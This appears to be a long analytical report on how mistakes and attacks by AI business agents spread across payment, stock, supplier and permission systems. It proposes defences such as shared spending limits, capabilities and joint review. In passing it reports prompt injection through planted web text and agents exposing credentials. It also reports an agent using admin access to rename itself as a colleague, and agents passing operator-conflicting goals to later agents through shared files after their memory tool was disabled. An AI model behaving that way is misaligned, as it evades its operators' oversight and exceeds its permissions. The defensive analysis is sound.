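Luitel lists five requirements for reliable evidence. A record should connect the user's account, the agent and the task; the limits should be specific to that task; investigators should be able to link different companies' records; a check should come before each action; and later changes should be detectable. AP2 meets much of this list for the payment itself. But Luitel also wants the agent's provider to keep the user's original request alongside the structured version that the user approved. With both, an investigator could look for a mistake in the translation. AP2's mandates have no standard field for the original request, and its designers want to keep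 users' conversations with their agents private. Better evidence of intent would therefore require some company to keep those conversations and show them in a dispute.

A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act of July 2026, would require certain agents to keep records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user authorized an agent. According to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require evidence connecting the user's request to the outcome across different companies' systems. Such evidence would matter most in deciding who bears the loss.

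### The case for a partial gate

AP2's designers present it as one security feature within a larger commerce protocol. In their threat model, an attacker may well persuade an agent to choose a bad product, but the mandate checks keep the worst-case effects "strictly bounded". For the sneakers, the limit is $200, even if the model reads a web page full of malicious instructions. Telling the model in its prompt to spend no more than $200 would not guarantee that limit.

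For a consumer, this is a strong reason to put the best control at the payment. Most of what a shopper stands to lose is money, and a bad choice of product usually costs nothing until someone pays for it. A control at that point can stop a loss whether it began with a misunderstanding, a fake shop or a software fault, and no one has to work out which. The argument is weaker for a firm whose agent can also sign contracts and edit records, because much of the possible harm doesn't involve a payment. The limit on losses also depends on the conditions the user sets, so someone who approves a generous budget and a long list of shops has agreed to a large possible loss.

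AP2's method could extend beyond payments, because others can define new types of mandate. A supplier could, for example, require one before accepting an order on credit. But this would work only with suppliers that required a mandate, and most people who receive an e-mail accepting their offer will ship the goods without one.

### Failures that pass between layers

Mao and colleagues studied how a failure in one part of an agent's financial system can cause harm in another. They divided the system into layers, such as the model's reasoning, its tools, the custody of keys and money, settlement and legal compliance. For each pair of layers, they asked whether a compromise in one could bypass the other's defences and cause harm there. They identified 12 such routes and judged four to be the most immediate risks.

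Planted text can cause the model to start a transaction, and a tool can give it false data that leads to a bad decision. A tool can also change a transaction after the model has decided correctly, and a compromised software component can alter transactions without anyone noticing.

AP2's checks would stop some of these failures. If a tool replaced the $199 payment with one for $500, or changed the payee, the new payment would not match the mandate. But if false data or planted text led the agent to a bad purchase within the user's conditions, the checks would not catch it, because all the signatures and amounts would be correct.

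Some of the 12 routes involve many small actions. For instance, an agent might split a large transfer into payments that are each below the amount a bank must report, and a limit on single payments would allow all of them.

The researchers also compared eight protocols and interfaces, including AP2, MPP and x402, on five kinds of security: agent integrity, transaction authorization, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. None covered all five. Agent integrity was outside the scope of the three payment protocols named here, so they check what an agent submits but not whether something has corrupted its reasoning.

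These findings come from a corpus of 142 papers, protocol documents and reports, so they show which failures are possible but not how often they happen. Mao and colleagues call some of the routes speculative. They focus on blockchain systems and largely leave out traditional payment networks, and their account of AP2, which includes escrow, does not match version 0.2. They mainly study attacks, but honest mistakes can follow some of the same routes. For example, a tool can give the model the wrong pack size by accident or on purpose, and the model is misled either way. Their layers mostly belong to the financial system, and they do not trace errors into a firm's stock records or supplier contracts.

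## How an error passes from one system to another

An agent's mistake about a pack size can spread through ordinary business software to a retailer's prices, warehouse and debts to suppliers, as an invented example shows.

### An order for 40 cases

A retailer's agent needs to buy 40 units of a product at $500 each, or $20,000 in total. The supplier sells the product in cases of ten, and its order form counts cases. The agent enters 40 instead of 4, so it orders 400 units for $200,000.

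The agent tries to pay by card, but the issuer refuses the payment because it exceeds the card's $25,000 limit. The supplier then offers a 30-day invoice, and the agent accepts. The retailer's stock record now shows 400 units on the way. Because of the expected surplus, a pricing program takes 20 percent off the $700 price of the 60 units already on hand, and a warehouse program books extra space for $3,000.

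The retailer's exposure, the amount it has at risk, is much larger than its likely loss. It owes $200,000, of which $180,000 is for 360 units it did not want, but it can resell those units or ask the supplier to take them back. If it recovers *r* dollars for each one after costs, it loses

360 × (500 − *r*) + 8,400 + 3,000 dollars.

The $8,400 is the revenue the retailer gives up on the 60 discounted units, assuming they would all have sold at full price. The total loss is $11,400 with a full refund (*r* = 500) and $47,400 if the retailer recovers only $400 a unit. The retailer would break even at about $532 a unit, which is possible for a product that normally sells for $700.

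An error like this can pass between systems along six paths, and the retailer's mistake takes three of them. Some of these paths have been studied more than others. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work published up to June 2026 and sorts it by the boundaries between an agent and five things: its user, its tools, the execution of its decisions, other agents, and outside content. Isolation means maintaining these boundaries so that, for example, an agent doesn't treat text on a web page as an instruction.

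Jing and colleagues found fairly mature tests for attacks through user input and outside content, but less systematic work on failures that cross several boundaries. They focus on attacks, and their boundaries separate the parts of an agent system rather than business domains. For example, an order and a payment may both cross the boundary between an agent and its tools.

### A wrong record that other programs read

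An error can pass from one system to another through a wrong value in a database, a shared file or an agent's notes. Other programs read the value and act on it with their own permissions, so an agent can affect systems it has no access to. The retailer's agent could not change prices or book warehouse space, but one entry of 400 incoming units led other programs to do both.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a similar case in data analysis. An agent builds a table but forgets to exclude deleted entries, and every later analysis that uses the table overstates its results. An agent's own memory can also carry errors into later work. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) points out that stored text can look harmless and still influence the agent's later output.

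Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured the first part of this path, from a wrong value to an agent's result. The agents used simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. Gurram ran the same tasks normally and with one value in the first tool call replaced by a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs and seven models, the share of wrong results rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. Among pairs in which the altered run produced no format errors, it rose by 44.7 percentage points.

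After the change, an agent generally had to repeat the call with the right value to get a correct result. The test used older models that already failed half the tasks, and no second program acted on their results. It therefore doesn't show how often a wrong stock record leads to a wrong price.

The retailer could stop the error by marking the 400 units as an agent's unreviewed order and having the pricing program ignore such entries. It could also hold any order several times larger than usual until a person reviews it. Comparing the stock record with the supplier's records would not help, because 400 units really are on the way.

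### A commitment that starts work at another firm

A retailer's agent can start work at a supplier by accepting an offer. If the supplier handles orders automatically, its software may reserve the stock, instruct a warehouse to pack it, book a carrier and issue an invoice. If the agent ordered because of an error in the retailer's stock record, the retailer can correct the record as soon as it finds the error, but it needs the supplier's help to stop the shipment.

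The supplier checks whether the retailer is likely to pay $200,000, and an established retailer may well pass. A careful salesperson might question an order ten times the usual size, but an automatic system will do so only if someone has programmed it to. The supplier also has little reason to delay a profitable sale.

The retailer could stop the error by applying its limit to commitments as well as payments. An accepted invoice for $200,000 would then exceed the same $25,000 limit as the card payment. The retailer could also agree with its suppliers that orders above that amount need a manager's signature.

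The case for this path rests on reasoning about how firms process orders, and evidence from agents is lacking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. None of the runs changed a shared or third-party system, but the tasks were question answering and programming in isolated environments, so the result does not show how often agents cause trouble at suppliers.

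### One credential accepted by several systems

A credential that a firm gives an agent for one job may also work in other systems. Each system checks whether the credential is valid and what it permits, but not which job the agent is doing. A mistake in one job can therefore change something unrelated to that job.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The task required only the ability to send a message, but the agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, so it could also edit user accounts. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

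A related problem in computer science is the confused deputy, in which a program uses authority from one source for a task that came from another. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates it with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that prepares code to run, had permission to write to files in a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

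One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory as the statistics file, as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to that directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records, even though the user did not have that permission. The compiler had authority from Tymshare to write the statistics and from the user to write the debugging output, but it had no way to indicate which authority it was using.

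Tymshare first added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that identify a resource and authorize its use. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply one for the output file and could not have supplied one for the billing records.

A general agent is in the same position as the compiler when it uses its principal's login to correct a delivery record at a supplier's request. With capabilities, the agent would receive access to one order and one delivery record instead of the whole stock system. AP2's payment tokens are similarly limited, each to one purchase.

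Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, tested how easily an agent uses access that its task does not require. The agent combined GPT-5.1 with five tools, including one for running commands. When its software environment contained secret credentials, the agent exposed them in all ten runs. After Goel removed the credentials, the agent exposed none in ten more runs. The scenarios were artificial and used a single model, so the rates don't apply to agents in general, but the difference suggests that removing unnecessary credentials works.

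Employees can also gain access to data through each other's agents. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and experts. One, who worked in healthcare, described how someone without access to patient records could read them through an agent created by a colleague who had access. The interviews show what practitioners worry about, but they don't measure how often this happens.

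### A change to software that later decisions depend on

An agent that can edit code or settings can cause errors long after it has finished its task. If it set the pack size in a reorder program to 1 instead of 10, the program would calculate that 40 units require 40 cases. Every later order for that product would be ten times too large, even if nobody used the agent again.

An agent may be able to change a program without direct access to it. Goel describes agents that can start a deployment pipeline, the automated process that tests and installs software. The pipeline often has broader permissions than the agent, including credentials for the systems a business runs on. In Goel's test, pipeline scripts exposed secrets in all ten runs without a policy check on the scripts, and in none of the ten runs with one. These results support the concern about the pipeline's broader access, but Goel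 did not trace the effect of a faulty change on later business decisions.

Software changes can also mislead an agent. In an example from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, someone renames columns in a database, but an agent keeps writing queries for the old version. Some queries fail, which reveals the problem, but others return wrong results without warning.

Software teams already have ways to catch these errors. They can test a changed program on inputs with known answers, such as an order for 40 units that should come to four cases. They can also require a second person to approve the change, or try it on a few products first. These practices work only if people follow them, and at Knight Capital nobody checked the technician's installation.

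### A task or message handed to another agent

When one agent passes a task or a figure to another, the receiving agent may accept it as correct and act on it with its own tools and permissions, which may differ from the first agent's.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a hypothetical error at a manufacturer. A forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K, and the agents after it do their jobs correctly with the wrong number. A procurement agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory's schedule, and a logistics agent books trucks and storage.

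Accurate messages can cause harm too. In another example, an agent at a retailer correctly predicts a surge in demand for old games consoles and tells two other agents. One orders large quantities, assuming prices will stay the same, while the other raises prices by 250 percent. Customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive.

Wang and colleagues found that in 10 of the 95 failed runs, the error began when a managing agent gave its team a garbled task or a different one. In 85 runs, the error spread across at least two kinds of state, such as an agent's working notes, messages between agents, and files. Typically, an agent formed a wrong assumption and sent it to another agent, and one of the two acted on it. A language model classified the errors, and the study did not measure its agreement with human annotators on these categories, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

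All of these runs failed, so they cannot show how often agents catch each other's mistakes. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes a more direct test that plants factual errors in chains of agents and tracks whether later agents correct, weaken, preserve or amplify them.

To stop an error at the handover, the first agent can pass on the user's original request and the source of each figure. The second agent could then check the sales chart itself. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in 2026 and found that some customer-service systems already pass on the full context. They also found that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose, except in coding, although agents working for different people could affect each other through shared documents and calendars.

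### A refusal that leads to another permitted route

When a step fails, an agent can try another, and its principal usually wants it to. If a card has expired, for example, paying by invoice is sensible. But a refusal may mean that the card doesn't work or that the purchase is too expensive, and the agent may receive the same message in both cases.

If the agent keeps its goal and finds another permitted action, it can still bring about the result that the first system blocked. The retailer's agent broke no rule by accepting ordinary credit terms from the supplier. The card limit prevented a $200,000 payment but did not apply to the $200,000 debt that replaced it.

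The refusal also gave the agent a chance to find its mistake, because the amount was ten times what the purchase should have cost. Wang and colleagues found that agents often miss such chances. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs.

In 34 runs, the agents responded to a problem, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the wrong assumption, just as the retailer's agent changed the payment method but kept the quantity.

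*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the case of an agent that finds one route blocked. The agents' instructions contained goals that conflicted with what their operators would want, and the agents could use a memory tool to store these goals for later agents to pursue. When researchers disabled the tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. Neither study tested spending limits, so it is unclear how often a purchasing agent would switch to credit after a refusal.

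The retailer could stop this by attaching the refusal to the order as well as the card. Any other way of completing the same order would then need a person's approval. But a legitimate order would also have to wait if the card had merely expired.

### The same paths in trading

A trading algorithm has a version of most of these paths.

| Path | Trading algorithm | Evidence for general agents |
|---|---|---|
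| Wrong record | Yes. Other programs read its positions and the prices of its trades. | Measured within an agent's own task, but only argued for business records |
| Commitment | Yes, in a fixed form. A trade obliges both sides to deliver money or shares. | Argued |
| Shared credential | Limited. A connection may reach several exchanges, but it carries only orders. | Measured in a small test |
| Changed software | It can malfunction after a change, but staff or other systems make the change. | A related risk measured in a small test |
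| Handed-over task | Yes, in a fixed form. One program passes orders to another. | Measured in failed question-answering and programming runs |
| Refusal and new route | Limited. It may send a rejected order to another exchange. | Related behaviour measured, but only argued for purchases |

Knight's losses involved a software change and the transfer of orders to a router. A wrong index price misled Citigroup's trader. The algorithms could pass these errors on only through orders and trades, whereas the retailer's error becomes a debt, a discount and a warehouse booking, each in a different system.

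### Why each check passes

None of the retailer's checks compares the order with the number of units the retailer wanted. This problem is simpler than the general one, which is that limits on single actions do not necessarily limit their combined effect.

The order form requires a whole number of cases, and 40 is a whole number. The card issuer correctly refuses a payment above its limit. The supplier finds that the retailer can pay, and the stock record matches the supplier's confirmation. The pricing program stays within its permitted discount range, and the warehouse booking fits the budget.

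The accounts department may later compare the invoice with the order and the delivery note, a standard protection against billing errors. All three will show 400 units because they all come from the same mistaken entry.

Gurram found a similar weakness when three language models judged the results of his test from a description of each task, without the correct values. They estimated that the altered tool calls had raised the error rate by 2.5 percentage points, while a program that could calculate the correct values measured an increase of 22 points. A second language model reviewing the retailer's order would have the same limitation if it saw only the order and the supplier's confirmation. It would also need the original request for 40 units and the pack size.

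Better isolation might not catch the mistake either. Jing and colleagues define a violation as a transfer that exceeds the trust, authority, capability or state allowed at a boundary. The agent was allowed to order from this supplier, accept its terms and update the stock record, so a wrong quantity within those permissions would not count as a violation. Their definition suits an attacker's instruction that gains authority it should not have, but catching an honest mistake also requires someone to check whether the content is right.

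### Why the cause is hard to find later

The retailer may first notice a fall in profit on the 60 discounted units, or it may notice nothing until the invoice is due. The sales team would find that the pricing program had followed its rule, and the warehouse team would find a booking that matched the expected delivery. Even someone who traced the discount and the booking back to the order would see an instruction to buy 40 and an order for 40, and would have to notice that one number counted units and the other counted cases.

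In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, errors often caused visible failures only after a long delay. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two datasets, the error typically entered 18 percent of the way through, and the visible failure typically followed after another 67 percent of the run's length. Human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake in each run, but in 37 runs the new analysis placed the origin earlier, usually because the plan or the agents' list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

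Human annotators can also attribute a failure to the wrong agent. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of the dataset, a model provider's content filter stopped the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The annotators attributed 21 of these 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator. This finding comes from searching the original logs for the crash, so it doesn't depend on the language model's classifications.

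In the survey by Elsayed and Jones, 76.1 percent of 370 executives involved in AI governance rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical. For the retailer, a useful trail would attach the same order number to the agent's instruction, the refused payment, the invoice, the discount and the warehouse booking. The retailer can add that number to its own systems, but it needs the supplier's cooperation to follow the order beyond them.

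## Why approving each action separately does not limit the whole

Before an agent starts work, a firm can review the agent's tools one at a time and decide what each may do. Every step in the retailer's mistaken order could pass such a review, because a purchasing agent is supposed to place orders, accept credit and update stock records. The harm came from the combination of steps, and an agent has far more possible combinations of steps than it has tools.

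### Counting the combinations

An agent with three types of action, such as ordering, paying and editing records, can carry out 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 different three-step sequences. The order matters because deleting a file is safe after copying it but not before.

| Tools | Pairs of different tools | Three-step sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 27 |
| 20 | 190 | 8,000 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 8,000,000 |

With twenty tools, a reviewer who spent two minutes on each pair could finish all 190 in a working day. At the same pace, the 8,000 three-step sequences would take about 33 eight-hour days. Real tasks often have more steps, and twenty tools allow more than ten trillion ten-step sequences, too many to review by hand.

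Even these figures leave out what the agent enters into each tool. Reading a customer's file and then sending an e-mail is ordinary work if the e-mail goes to the customer, but a data breach if it goes to a competitor. Most sequences, however, are harmless or pointless, such as looking up the same price three times, so the count measures how much work a complete review would take, not how dangerous the agent is.

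Separate spending limits can also add up to a much larger total. Suppose an agent can spend through a company card, bank transfers, a digital wallet, a cloud-computing account and supplier credit, each with its own $10,000 limit. The agent can spend $50,000 without exceeding any of them. A limit on each payment is weaker still, because the agent can repeat a permitted payment, just as a faulty trading algorithm can repeat a small order.

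One person who approves every payment may notice the pattern, because people remember earlier requests. But if the five kinds of spending go to five different managers, each sees only a reasonable request for $10,000.

A firm can limit overall spending by checking each payment against a shared total. This does not work for many harmful combinations, because they consist of two actions of different kinds, which cannot be added together.

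### Why one person may not do both

An employee who can both add suppliers to a firm's records and pay them can invent a supplier and send it money. Firms have long prevented this by giving the two tasks to different people, which is called separation of duties. Each task is necessary and harmless by itself, so the rule has to restrict doing both.

The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* describes how the computer scientists David Clark and David Wilson brought this idea into computer security. Military systems mainly protected secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that most businesses care more about keeping their records accurate. According to *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes on their 1987 paper, they wanted to restrict what even authorized users could do to a firm's data.

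The simplest version of the rule never gives one person both permissions, which may be impractical in a small firm. A more flexible version, dynamic separation of duties, lets an employee hold both permissions but not use them on the same transaction. Nash and Poland give a real commercial example of such a policy. The security mechanisms that the US government's criteria called for could not enforce it by themselves, but Nash and Poland found that firms could implement it efficiently. To enforce it, the system needs a record of who carried out the first step, so a check that looks only at the current action is not enough.

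A firm can easily break the rule by accident when it sets up a general agent. An agent with one tool for supplier records and another for payments holds both duties, even though a manager may have had a good reason to approve each tool. The firm could divide the work between two agents with separate credentials, so that an attacker who took control of one agent could not use it to complete the whole fraud. This would do less to prevent mistakes, because two agents built on the same model and reading the same faulty record could easily make the same error.

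### Who could end up with a permission

Separation of duties works only if the division lasts. An agent without permission to pay might get it later, for example by creating a new account that has it. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studied whether anyone could predict such changes.

A computer's permissions can be represented as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists what that subject may do to that object. A command changes the table by first checking for certain permissions and, if it finds them, carrying out basic operations in order, such as adding a permission or creating a file.

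In one of Harrison and colleagues' examples, Sam creates a file called Data, which makes him its owner, and gives Joe permission to read it. Only the owner can grant access in this system, and ownership cannot be transferred, so Joe cannot let anyone else read the file. Working out who could gain access is harder when a system has many commands and one command can make another possible. Harrison and colleagues call a system safe for a permission if no sequence of commands can put that permission in a cell that did not already contain it.

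They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every possible system. They showed that a table of permissions can imitate any computer program, with a permission spreading only if the program reaches a particular final state. Computer scientists already knew that no algorithm can predict for every program whether it will reach such a state. An algorithm that could always predict the spread of permissions would make that prediction possible, so it cannot exist.

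A particular system may still be safe, and it may be possible to prove it. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to one in programming language design. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but designers can choose a grammar from a class they know how to check.

They also found two kinds of system for which an algorithm always gives an answer. In the first, each command carries out only one basic operation. They considered this unrealistic, since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. In the second, no command can create new subjects or objects. For a large system of this kind, the algorithm may take far too long. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, but its main results stand.

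Other systems are much easier to check. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes one that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year and that can be checked in time proportional to its size. Li and Tripunitara (2005), in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, reject as a "myth" the belief that the question is undecidable whenever owners can grant access to their own files. They give an algorithm for one widely studied scheme of this kind. Its running time grows with the cube of the input's size, so a system twice as large takes about eight times as long to check.

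The practical lesson for a firm is to restrict how an agent's permissions can change. An agent that can open accounts, install programs and grant them access is closer to the general case, where no method always works. If the firm fixes the agent's permissions in advance and nothing the agent does can change them, the firm can read them from the table. But the table does not show what the agent could do by combining them.

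### Permitted steps and a forbidden result

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies this second problem. It defines a compositional authorization failure as a run in which every action is permitted but the whole run violates the user's policy, or a pair of runs that violate the policy only when taken together.

The policy requires an agent to stay within its task, disclose only what its purpose justifies, avoid using information from forbidden sources, respect the user's consent, and have any authority it received from someone else confirmed again before using it. Consent applies to the total disclosed as well as to each disclosure. Suppose a user lets an agent tell an outside company about up to three free slots in her calendar. The agent may send any one slot, but sending a fourth breaks the agreement, even though the fourth message looks just like the first.

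The researchers tested two language models on a calendar task with a cumulative limit of this kind. Each model did the task 60 times with no check, 60 times with a check that compared each action with the stated purpose, and 60 times with a check that kept a running total.

| Check | Qwen3-30B: runs that broke the limit | Gemma-4: runs that broke the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
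| Each action against the purpose | 20 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Running total | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

For Qwen3-30B, the difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.85). The purpose check made no measurable difference because each disclosure did serve the purpose. The zero in the last row is expected, since a check that refuses anything above the limit should produce a zero if it works properly. Pandey and colleagues describe it as confirmation that the check did what they designed it to do. The more informative result is that the running total blocked none of 120 harmless runs, though the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 5 percent.

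The results for Gemma-4 show that a missing check does not always lead to a failure. The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a consent task ten times, and it never went beyond what the user had allowed, but ten runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 26 percent. In both cases, a firm would be relying on the model's good behaviour, which might change with a new version.

Pandey and colleagues examined the published designs of six protection systems for agents and judged that only two could enforce a cumulative consent limit exactly. They did not run the systems, so this is a best-case estimate of what the designs allow. They also proved that some violations can be seen only by comparing different runs, so no monitor that looks at one run at a time can detect them without raising false alarms. The calendar test does not depend on that result, because a single run contains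 all the disclosures the check has to add up.

The evidence is limited to artificial tasks, and the test of the three checks covered only two models. It still supports distinguishing between making a check stricter and giving it more information. Even with a better model or a more suspicious prompt, the purpose check would have had no record of what the agent had already disclosed.

### Blocking a combination without stopping the work

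A running total works when the parts are similar enough to add. But information can become sensitive when someone combines different pieces, such as a customer's name from one system and a medical purchase from another.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deny Without Disabling*, using teams of agents that share information. They split protected records into pieces that were each acceptable alone. A program then checked the pieces either one by one or all together, with the same proposed action and policy in both cases. When it checked them one by one, 413 of 480 forbidden actions went ahead, compared with none when it checked them together. The agents completed 459 of 480 permitted actions under either method, so joint review stopped the forbidden actions without blocking more of the permitted ones.

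The researchers built these cases so that separate review would not recognize the record. The 86 percent failure rate therefore shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. In a more natural test, agents wrote their own messages from the pieces they received, and another agent recovered the forbidden record in only 3 of 60 pairs of runs. But the teams delivered the record in only 15 of the 60 runs where they were supposed to. The low recovery rate may partly reflect agents that were bad at putting the pieces together, and more capable agents might recover the forbidden record more often.

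Zhang and colleagues measure a control by whether it stops the forbidden use and still allows the required one. They set *D* = 1 if the forbidden use happens and *A* = 1 if the required use succeeds, with each being 0 otherwise. The score for each pair of uses is

(1 − *D*) × *A*,

which is 1 only if the control gets both right. A control that blocks everything scores 0, as does one that allows everything.

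A firm can most easily prevent a dangerous combination by forbidding everything that could contribute to it, but this also blocks legitimate actions. An agent that may never send bank details cannot tell a customer where to pay. Zhang and colleagues tried a control that blocked all data of a sensitive type. It withheld most of the forbidden values but never got both halves of a pair right. When the control also identified the particular record and its permission, and ordinary software enforced the decision, it got about 99 percent of the pairs right.

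A joint reviewer also has to know which pieces of information belong together. In another test, the researchers spread a record across as many agents as possible. All the information was still available, but in 19 of 168 cases the checking program could not connect the pieces to one record. A firm that wants to review combinations therefore has to track the source of its agents' information as well as its content.

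### Parisel's influence graph

Joint review takes place while agents are working, but *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to look for dangerous combinations beforehand. The method combines a firm's organisation chart and its agents' permissions with the firm's own sensitivity ratings and security rules. Under this approach, an agent whose permissions reach into distant parts of the firm deserves more attention than one that works in a single part.

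Parisel draws the firm as a tree. The whole firm is at depth 0, its main units are at depth 1, and individual resources, such as a payment system or a file, are at the ends of the branches. The distance between two different resources is

2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the depth of the lowest unit that contains both of them. If they have only the whole firm in common, *D* is 0 and the distance is 0.5. If they belong to the same department and departments are directly below the firm, *D* is 1 and the distance is 0.125. Each further level divides the distance by four.

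The formula then multiplies this distance by a weight between 1 and 2 for the more sensitive of the two resources. In Parisel's example, the finance and engineering departments are both part of a unit called Operations, at depth 1. Wire transfers belong to finance, and the list of contents for a software release belongs to engineering. Both resources have a weight of 1.75, so the distance between them is 1.75 × 0.125, or about 0.219.

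The influence graph has a point for each agent. One agent can influence another if it can change something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The graph has an arrow from the first to the second if the distance between the permissions involved also reaches a chosen threshold. For agents connected only by a shared resource, Parisel takes this distance to be the largest between anything the first can change and anything the second can read. Everything an agent can reach by following the arrows counts towards its autonomy.

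One finance agent in the example can change wire transfers and write to a queue of signing authorizations. Its own permissions are at most 0.055 apart. An engineering agent reads that queue and can also read the list of contents for the software release. This link between the agents increases the finance agent's reach to 0.219, which is still below the example's limit of 0.5 for a single agent. Parisel's method flags the pair anyway because an entry in the queue can authorize the engineering agent's access to the list, so the finance agent can influence the same agent whose access it approves.

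The graph shows some indirect connections that a list of permissions would not show. For example, it would connect an agent that edits stock records to another that reads them to set prices, if the distance between their permissions reached the threshold. A computer can also easily compare all the combinations, since twenty agents with twenty permissions each give at most 152,000 pairs.

Little evidence supports the numbers. Parisel chose the weights by hand, and each firm has to choose its own threshold. The example sets the threshold at exactly 0.21875, the distance between its finance and engineering resources. At 0.22, three of the four arrows would disappear, including the ones the method uses to find both of its suspicious pairs. The example firm is invented, and no field data show whether agents with a longer reach make more mistakes or more expensive ones.

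The distance also depends more on the organisation chart than on what an agent can do. Supplier records and payments, the classic pair in separation of duties, often belong to the same finance department, so they would be at most 0.0625 apart in Parisel's example. An analyst would have to separately identify the danger of combining them. Moving a team to another department would change its agents' distances even though their abilities stayed the same. Since the formula compares resources, the distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero.

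Parisel acknowledges that the model leaves out the type of operation, the order of actions and financial loss. The graph is best for choosing which agents a person should examine first. A low score is not good evidence that a combination is safe.

### When a short list is enough

Counting possible sequences may exaggerate the problem, because many business workflows have only a few dangerous combinations and experienced staff already know most of them. In purchasing, they might name three pairs: creating a supplier and paying it, changing a supplier's bank details and approving its next invoice, and placing an order and confirming that the goods arrived. A firm with twenty tools could forbid those pairs, or require a person's approval whenever an agent tried to take both actions in a pair for the same supplier, instead of judging 8,000 sequences.

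This answer works well for an agent with a few narrow tools. Separation of duties has always worked this way, without anyone listing every possible fraud. Parisel's method also requires the firm to list which domains must stay apart and which approvals give access to which resources. A firm can choose a permission system simple enough to check how permissions could change, so the undecidability theorem does not rule out this approach either.

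A list of forbidden pairs is a weaker safeguard when the agent has a browser or a code interpreter, because it assumes that the firm can tell which actions belong to which half of a pair. With a browser, an agent can add a supplier on one page and pay it on another, but a list of its tools would show only the browser. The firm would have to enforce the rule in the supplier and payment systems themselves. It can do this in systems it runs, but it may have no way to add a rule to a supplier's website.

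A list of forbidden combinations also doesn't help when the combination is normal and only the content is wrong. The retailer's agent placed an order, accepted an invoice and updated the stock record, as it should for every purchase on credit. Forbidding that sequence would prevent the retailer from buying anything on credit through the agent. A shared budget for payments and commitments could have stopped the order because of its size, while tracking where data goes would be a suitable control against the leak of a customer's file.

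If a firm replaces general tools with narrow ones, a short list of risky combinations of actions can cover more of its work. An agent that can order only from approved suppliers, through a form that fixes the delivery address, has few risky combinations left. But it also cannot find a new supplier when the approved ones run out of stock, and the firm may have wanted a general agent for exactly that purpose.

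## Whether links between systems enlarge an error or absorb it

The retailer's mistaken order for 40 cases reached a supplier, a pricing program and a warehouse. Each link carried the mistake further but also gave another person or program a chance to notice it. Physicists and engineers have modeled how failures spread between connected systems such as power grids and communication networks. In their models, links can turn a limited failure into a total collapse, though some more realistic models give the opposite result.

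### Two networks that collapse together

The best-known model of links enlarging an error is in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010). Its example is a power grid and the computer network that controls it. The power stations can't operate without the computers, which need electricity from the stations.

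In the model, a node is one part of a network, such as a power station or a computer. Links connect nodes within the same network. A dependency connects a node to one in the other network that it cannot work without, so if a station fails, the computer that depends on it fails too. The model also treats a node as useless if it is outside the largest connected group in its own network.

A cascade starts when some randomly chosen stations fail, along with the computers that depend on them. These failures cut other nodes off from the largest connected group, and those nodes fail too. Because the two networks have different internal links, a node can be cut off in one network while the node that depends on it is still connected in the other. The dependent node then fails as well, which can cut off more nodes. This repeats until no more nodes fail.

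For two large random networks, suppose every node has *k* links on average and depends on exactly one node in the other network. If *p* is the share of nodes left after the first failure, the share *P* that survives the whole cascade satisfies

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))².

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node still has a link to the surviving group. It is squared because the node needs such a link in both networks. For a single network, the formula is the same without the square. With *k* = 4, the two formulas give these results:

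| Left after the first failure | Final share, one network | Final share, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |

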